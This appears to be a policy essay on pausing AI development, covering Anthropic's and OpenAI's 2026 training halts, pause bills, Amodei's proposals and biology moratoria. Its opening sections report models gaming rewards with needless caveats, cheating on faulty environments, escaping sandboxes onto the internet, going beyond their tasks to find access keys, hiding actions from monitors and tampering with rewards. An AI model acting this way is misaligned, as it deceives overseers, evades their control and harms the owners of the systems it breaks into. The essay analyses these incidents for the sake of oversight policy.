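Anthropic had begun to interrupt its own work in February, when its staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in reinforcement learning, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. It was also adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The staff discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks before continuing. This resembles the idea of pausing a run partway for inspection, although here the developer's own staff did the inspecting.

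The underlying problem was the quality of the environments, meaning the practice tasks and the software that scores them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and models were learning to cheat on the faulty ones. Some runs had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, a narrower measure than stopping training. Staff rebuilt the software, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and reinstated those only after repair.

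In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to product work, and most had done so by early summer. Most moratorium proposals are less specific about how a pause would end, though Anthropic did not publish its criteria.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident a few days later. Anthropic acknowledged that its spring security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

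Anthropic then paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, while other training continued. During that time, engineers built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. They adapted the version used in training so that it would not give the model a reason to learn evasion. By 31 August, most of the work had resumed, and the remaining environments still needed manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR but restarted without waiting for it.

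In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the problem, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. The admission is evidence against making a moratorium depend on a failed test, because the tests in use that spring would not have triggered one.

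Anthropic also ran an experiment relevant to whether the April clean-up was worthwhile. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour, and hence that repairing them was useful. However, the experiment probably overstates what the freeze achieved, because an ordinary training run mixes faulty environments with many sound ones, and it doesn't show that the repairs required a freeze.

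### OpenAI's second halt

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, weeks after the company had tightened its controls. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI says its pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, which points to 20 September. Shortly before the pause, it emerged that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. They found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

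This halt was broader than the one in August. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and suspended their internal use with tools. The reports mention no interruption for customers, who presumably kept access to the models they already used.

OpenAI spent part of the eleven days attacking its own systems. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software. Its maintainers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI warned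 them, so the pause also benefited other users of the software.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after repairing the flaws, barring internet access and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement does not rule out routes that agents could exploit with some effort.

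The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that an outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

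### The delay of Anthropic's next flagship model

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining until January, the only one of these halts that did not follow a known fault. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He said the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models.

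Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic postponed the release of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It also held back the full internal deployment of an advanced model for further testing, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continued and should recover some of the lost time, making the real delay shorter than the pause itself.

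The transfer of staff may slow Anthropic more than the new date does. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They are building restricted computing clusters, replacing outside software with the company's own, and improving pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. They also assess important new training methods for safety before anyone uses them. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

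Anthropic will begin training in January if it decides that it has made enough progress on safety and security. Otherwise, it may extend the delay. Embedded evaluators have started work at the company, but thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed, and may be too short for a difficult problem. A month after disclosing the July incidents, Anthropic was still trying to establish whether its models had realised they were on the real internet. But the trial could show how much a wait costs and which kinds of work employees try to exempt from it.

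### Rivals and investors

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases, and it found the three incidents. The two companies' summer pauses therefore overlapped without any agreement between them. Axios wrote at the time that both were pausing or slowing parts of their work, "but neither is stopping".

In November there was no such shared cause. Altman and Brockman answered Amodei's essay by proposing a ceiling on superintelligence, which would apply later, and OpenAI had been training its frontier models again since 1 October. Amodei believes that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". By his account, some recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure it has adopted, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and competitors then take an interest in the measure. Embedded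 evaluators fit this account, since Anthropic committed to them first and OpenAI followed. A delay is a harder test of the theory, because a company that declines to copy one gains time on its rival, whereas a company that declines to copy an evaluator programme may lose some recruits.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He estimates that US models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up roughly 12 to 23% of that lead if Chinese developers kept to their schedule and nothing made up the lost time.

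HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company's shares were up 8% at $99 on the day of the announcement. The figure seems to have been taken during trading, so it may differ from the closing price. This was the company's first major announcement since its stock market listing, and a single day's movement can have many causes. Still, the rise weakens the claim that shareholders will force out any manager who slows down. But Anthropic had postponed a model that had no customers yet and kept selling its existing models. Investors might react very differently to a year-long delay or one that reduced revenue.

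### Who decided to restart

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop, fixed the problems and decided that the repairs were good enough. Two of those decisions look doubtful in hindsight. OpenAI resumed training in August and had to stop again in September. Most of Anthropic's teams had met their exit criteria by early summer, shortly before the company discovered that it had been neglecting third-party evaluations. The repairs may have prevented something worse, and OpenAI says it contained the September incident, so neither case proves that the restart was reckless. But both suggest that developers tend to test for faults they have already thought of, which is a reason to give someone else a say in the restart.

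The record provides much less evidence about longer halts. OpenAI's two halts of frontier training, the broadest of the year, lasted two weeks and eleven days respectively. A company can stop training for that long and keep its staff, chips and income. Companies also chose halts they could manage, so their experience probably understates how much a halt chosen by a government would hurt them.

The public had no part in these pauses. Neither company's August announcement provided for a public consultation, and Anthropic planned to consult no outside parties except its external partners about its new testing rules. OpenAI announced its October restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. In his November essay, Amodei accepted that the public is entitled to know the company's thinking, actions and policy recommendations. However, whether training begins in January depends on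 Anthropic's own assessment, and the reported plan gives the public no opportunity to object.

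## Pauses ordered by law

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to begin pretraining. A statute could give such decisions to a public official, apply them to competitors that had made no promises, and punish anyone who ignored them. A statute is also harder to withdraw than a company policy, because repealing it requires another vote.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argue for their bill on these grounds. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office quoted old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their safeguards fell behind, and said none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". That was too harsh. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training that summer, although Anthropic had already dropped the promise the office quoted.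 Casar made the point better when he told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September 2026 and published a one-page summary. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the introduction to 3 September, apparently because of a mix-up with the announcement.

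The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the press release of 23 September, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the first announcement, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the permanent ban already applied to a product on the market. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering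 humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The ban also extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Current models already deceive people in some tests, so this part of the ban could affect them, depending on how much deception counts.

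The temporary pause is separate from the ban and has a clearer scope. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new federal department would adjust every year. Assuming about six operations per weight per token, a model with 300 billion weights reaches the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, would fall below it. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Customers could presumably keep using models already on the market.

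Because the pause covers later training as well as pretraining, it could also stop companies from repairing models already in use. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but that department would not yet exist when the pause began.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The government could meet these administrative conditions without anyone having learned how to control a more capable model. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and the Senate could do so by delaying the confirmation of its head. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and having the department issue weak rules.

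After the pause, a licensing system would require companies to submit plans before developing an advanced system and to get approval before releasing it. The department could also order a dangerous system taken off the internet, altered or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from licensing, and the pause would mainly keep companies from racing ahead while officials set it up.

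The sponsors' summary provides for an advisory board of AI experts but sets no research programme or deadline for results, and it includes no public consultation on whether to resume. Federal agencies normally have to publish draft rules and invite comments, so the public could probably comment on the safety rules that set the terms for resuming, but the decision to resume would already be in the statute. An earlier bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is more specific about research. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a report to Congress due in 360 days. A pause could use the same deadline, so that legislators had test results when it was due to end.

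Company decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other offenders could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, and could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. These penalties would probably deter executives more than any fine that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could absorb.

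### Stopping construction instead of training

Sanders had taken a different approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. It covers sites used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, wanted to give the government time to create federal safeguards, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

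Existing data centres could continue to operate, so the moratorium would not stop any training runs on the day it took effect. Its effect would grow over time as developers competed for a fixed supply of computing power. They could postpone the shortage by moving chips from serving customers to training, and better methods would let them get more out of the same machines. A ban on upgrades would limit them further if it covered replacing old chips with new ones, but the bill does not define "upgrading".

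A halt on construction is at least easy to observe, because neighbours can see a large building site and the Secretary of Energy could use inspections and subpoenas to find out what is happening there. The bill is much weaker on punishment. It lets the secretary make future permits conditional on compliance, but it has no fines or prison terms for people who build anyway.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective. They would also have to give workers a share of the gains from AI and protect them from losing their jobs to it. New data centres would have to create union jobs, and could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. A breakthrough in AI safety would therefore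 not satisfy any of the conditions by itself.

These conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. Their force is political, because the bill changes who benefits when Congress does nothing. At present, opponents of AI regulation do. Under the moratorium, they would have to pass a law before anyone could build again, and supporters of regulation could demand concessions in return.

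S. 4214 requires a form of public consent, because affected communities must gain the power to approve or reject a data centre. But a town would be voting on one site, and its residents might object to the noise while having no view on frontier AI. The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to report quarterly on energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, but it does not require any safety research.

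To keep development from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without comparable laws. The comparison covers the whole list of conditions, so a country with strict AI safety rules but no local veto over data centres might not qualify. The ban could apply to close US allies as well as to China.

### Amodei's alternative

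The legislation Amodei outlined in November does not include a general pause. He opposes one partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution, arguing that one careless company could endanger everyone, and compares the rules he wants to those for aviation and medicines, according to Diario TI.

His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

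- Companies assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
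- Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company, under a system similar to banking supervision.
- The waiting period of 60 to 90 days applies to every significantly more capable model.
- Capability thresholds limit training and deployment until safety improves to match.

The biggest difference between the two proposals is that Sanders and Casar's bill would make every covered training run illegal until the department was ready, whereas Amodei's plan would let a run go ahead unless a regulator stopped it. His plan could still produce a moratorium in practice, since a regulator who found that no company met the safety standard for the next capability level could block them all. But the regulator would need evidence for that decision, while the bill would stop all covered runs as officials gathered it.

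The waiting period would restrict a fast developer more than a slow one. A company that trained one significantly stronger model a year could not use its newest model for capability work for two or three months of that year. If it trained four, the waits would total 240 to 360 days. In effect, any model helping to build its successor would be at least 60 days old. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

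Whether a model triggers a wait depends on what "significantly" means. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If each model in such a series were only slightly better than the last, none might trigger a wait, even if the four together made a large advance. A drafter could prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the last one that had completed its waiting period.

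Several critics consider the whole plan too weak. Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The criticism was slightly unfair because Amodei's blog post proposed a law, though only in outline, while Casar had a bill.

### Vague terms and old thresholds

A law that threatens people with prison has to make clear what it forbids. The permanent ban does this poorly because engineers cannot look up how many domains count as "most domains" or when a model becomes capable of disempowering humanity. The recklessness requirement would protect people who made an honest mistake, and the department could publish more precise tests. Until then, cautious companies might avoid harmless work, while others might risk breaking the law by interpreting it narrowly. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors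 for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

The compute threshold is much clearer, though it will go out of date. LawAI recommends that legislators make such definitions quick and easy to update. An annual adjustment partly meets this recommendation, but better training methods could make the number obsolete between adjustments, and there might be no secretary in office to change it during the first months of the pause. Amodei's outline contains no number that would need updating.

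### Who gains from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier companies favour firms that can afford large legal teams. He says the incumbents would write the rules and keep everyone else out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies addresses only part of this objection. A start-up would be exempt until it came close to the frontier, and would then face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the leaders.

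The Sanders and Casar pause could protect incumbents more directly. A company could keep selling a model already on the market, while a challenger with a finished but unreleased model would have to wait. But the incumbent could not improve its product, while rivals below 10^25 operations could improve theirs. The data centre moratorium would favour whoever already owned large data centres, because nobody could build new ones to compete. These advantages would grow with the length of the halt, so the objection is strongest for a pause with no firm end date.

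A safety rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be justified, because the danger may be real and the rule necessary. The practical remedy is to keep that company from drafting the thresholds or choosing its own evaluators.

### Whether the regulator would be competent

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with that power could use it to punish a company that displeased the government, or misunderstand the evidence. Amodei wants officials to follow a clear procedure, which would make abuse easier to challenge but would not give them technical knowledge.

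thezvi is more worried that companies would outwit the regulator. He asks who would audit the risk reports and doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its real policy. Embedded evaluators would help, because they could compare a report with what the company's staff were actually doing.

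This objection is particularly serious for the Sanders and Casar bill, which would require a new department to hire experts from the same small pool as the companies. If the department hired slowly, the pause would continue for reasons unrelated to safety, and if it hired quickly and badly, companies would resume under rules its staff could not enforce. Congress could reduce the risk by building up an existing agency before ordering a pause.

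### Antitrust law

Competition law is an obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and US courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train new models for six months, the government or their customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products.

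A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different, for instance by presenting the pause as a narrow safety standard, but they would still face legal risk.

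A pause ordered by Congress largely avoids the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also exempt a voluntary pause from antitrust law. The exemption would have to be narrow, or companies could use meetings about training schedules to coordinate prices and wages.

### Congress and the courts

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and will take control in January 2027. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers in the House,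 wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from the first day.

The election improves the chances of a hearing much more than the chances of a law. Both of Sanders's bills were still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

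Not all supporters of AI regulation want a pause, either. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban on AI advances a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and economic progress. Casar responds to such criticism by saying that his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. In November, voters approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes attributes those results mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

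Milder bills are more likely to win support from both parties. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their own bill. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. None of these measures would stop a training run, but reporting rules could give a later Congress better evidence for deciding whether to order a pause.

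A lawsuit seeks to stop development without waiting for Congress. The headline of *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as the defendants and quotes the warning "They could destroy the world". In a US federal court, plaintiffs generally have to show a concrete and imminent injury to themselves, which is difficult when the feared harm is a future catastrophe that would affect everyone. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of actual harm, but they mainly support claims by the organisations whose systems the AI agents entered. Even a successful suit would normally bind only the defendants and those working with them. The judge would also have to decide when the danger had passed, without the help of an expert agency.

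## Tying a pause to research: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill could end without any new safety research. Biologists have several times tried to tie pauses to research by stopping a line of experiments, investigating the danger and then deciding how to continue. Their record is mixed, mainly because the investigation often came too late or left the hardest question unanswered.

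### The letter of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually attached this "recombinant" DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and let *Escherichia coli* multiply it. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped, nobody could predict where those genes would end up.

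Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and the biochemist Paul Berg formed a committee. Berg had already given up an experiment with a tumour virus. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other researchers were requesting plasmids for the same kind of work. His committee met at MIT in April 1974 and agreed to call for a temporary halt.

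Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* on 26 July, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was building plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They recommended caution, but no halt, for experiments joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

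They proposed a research programme in the same letter. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to prevent the spread. It ended almost entirely because they met the second condition.

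### Asilomar

When about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they still had almost no data on the hazards of recombinant DNA. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them do so. Molecular biologists did not normally run experiments on these questions, and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

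The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should resume, because they had realised they could also reduce the risk by engineering bacteria and plasmids that barely multiply outside a laboratory. They expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and combined them with physical barriers at four levels.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of work at this level |
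|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Most DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, filtered vacuum lines, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals and birds |
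| High | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Adding drug resistance to the more virulent human pathogens |

Researchers were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

Most work with tumour-virus DNA, which the 1974 letter had put on hold, could now go ahead in a moderate-risk laboratory, but only in weakened bacteria. Those bacteria were still under development, so the participants were relying on a promise. The arrangement was sensible, though, because the risky experiments would have to wait if the bacteria were late.

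In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines for the research it funds. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976, apparently counting until the guidelines were issued, although for many experiments it had ended at Asilomar. Evidence on the hazards came in the late 1970s, when NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. This research helped to correct the guidelines, which NIH relaxed in stages, but it came too late to inform the decision to resume experiments.

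The guidelines lasted much longer than the halt. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The new policy would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

### Why scientists complied, and who had no say

Many scientists protested the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Since nobody inspected laboratories, this can only mean that no violation is known, though compliance seems to have been very good.

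The recombinant DNA moratorium was fairly easy to obey. It covered a small part of molecular biology, and a meeting was already planned, so researchers could work on something else for a few months. The committee behind the letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, and other researchers were requesting plasmids from laboratories like theirs. A biologist who ignored the letter risked losing these suppliers' goodwill and, later, NIH grants. Waiting would not cost anyone sales either, because the methods did not yet have any practical application, as Berg and colleagues noted in 1975.

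The people at risk from an accident had little influence. All five members of the organising committee were scientists, as were most participants, apart from some lawyers. They wanted laboratory staff told about the hazards and trained to handle them, but did not propose letting staff or neighbours vote on whether to proceed. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, insisted on their own review in 1976. The statement also covers accidental escape but not deliberate misuse.

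### The bird flu researchers' sixty days

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. This was gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that may make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters of such research hope to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, but critics fear that the experiments could start one.

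On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered any research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, according to Bio-IT World's *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause* (2012). Researchers also stopped experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka. They had partly modelled it on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

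The flu pause only loosely resembled the recombinant DNA one. Berg's committee had asked for experiments on the hazards, whereas the flu researchers wanted time for discussion and proposed no new research into risk. Nine months later, Fouchier and two fellow organisers said the purpose had been to give researchers time "to explain the benefits of such work" and the precautions in place. That suggests they had already decided that the work should continue.

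*Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt* (AFP, 2012) reported that some experts thought 60 days might be too short. The researchers later extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory safety. In October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) cited careful national reviews as a reason to resume. Those reviews reached different conclusions about containment. Dutch advisers found an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level sufficient, but Canada's public health agency required the highest level for H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people.

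About a year after the pause began, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They said its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The scientists whose work had caused the alarm helped start the pause and define its scope, and they decided when it ended.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain studies of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It did so after a series of accidents in its own laboratories that were unrelated to the H5N1 experiments. According to HHS, the federal health department, the pause applied to research that would make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets. Officials also asked scientists doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. Newsday's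 *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* added that research on naturally occurring strains could generally continue.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 federally funded projects that the pause initially affected. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, put the number at 21 and said that NIH had made exceptions for ten. The rules allowed exceptions for urgent work in the national interest. These exceptions protected useful research, but they also let nearly half of the halted projects go ahead before anyone had settled the policy.

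NIH also had to decide which projects the pause covered. Managers flagged a proposal to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses and test whether the results infected animal and human cells, according to emails published in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that campaigns against such research. An NIH committee let the project proceed. That decision may have been defensible, because the pause named only three groups of viruses. But NIH had an interest in how the rule was interpreted, since it was funding the work.

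This pause did come with a proper inquiry. NIH commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had been involved in the 2012 debate, advised on the study's design and then used the study to make recommendations. Gryphon completed its report in 2016, and in May of that year the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed additional oversight, namely work likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen.

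The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding opponent of these experiments, objects in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that the study came only after the controversy had begun, dealt mainly with biological risks and never weighed them against the benefits. The last criticism is partly misdirected, because the weighing was the board's job more than the consultancy's. His point about timing is stronger. Collins and two senior NIH colleagues published an article titled "A flu risk worth taking" in December 2011, three years before the agency they led commissioned the study that was supposed to establish whether the risk was worth taking.

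NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals likely to create especially dangerous pathogens would now go through an additional review before receiving money. According to Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021), an unnamed NIH official told Vanity Fair that colleagues had greeted the new framework with shrugs and that "everyone's gone wink-wink" and continued the research. One anonymous remark is poor evidence of widespread evasion, but it is consistent with a system in which scientists and their funder decided which proposals counted as dangerous.

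The benefits also remained in dispute. Years later, the congressional watchdog GAO was still reviewing literature from 2019 to 2024 to see what the riskiest gain-of-function research had produced.

### The order of May 2025

The Biden administration wrote a broader oversight policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that required a replacement policy. The order also called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was complete. It allowed 120 days for the policy and 180 days for a strategy on research without federal funding.

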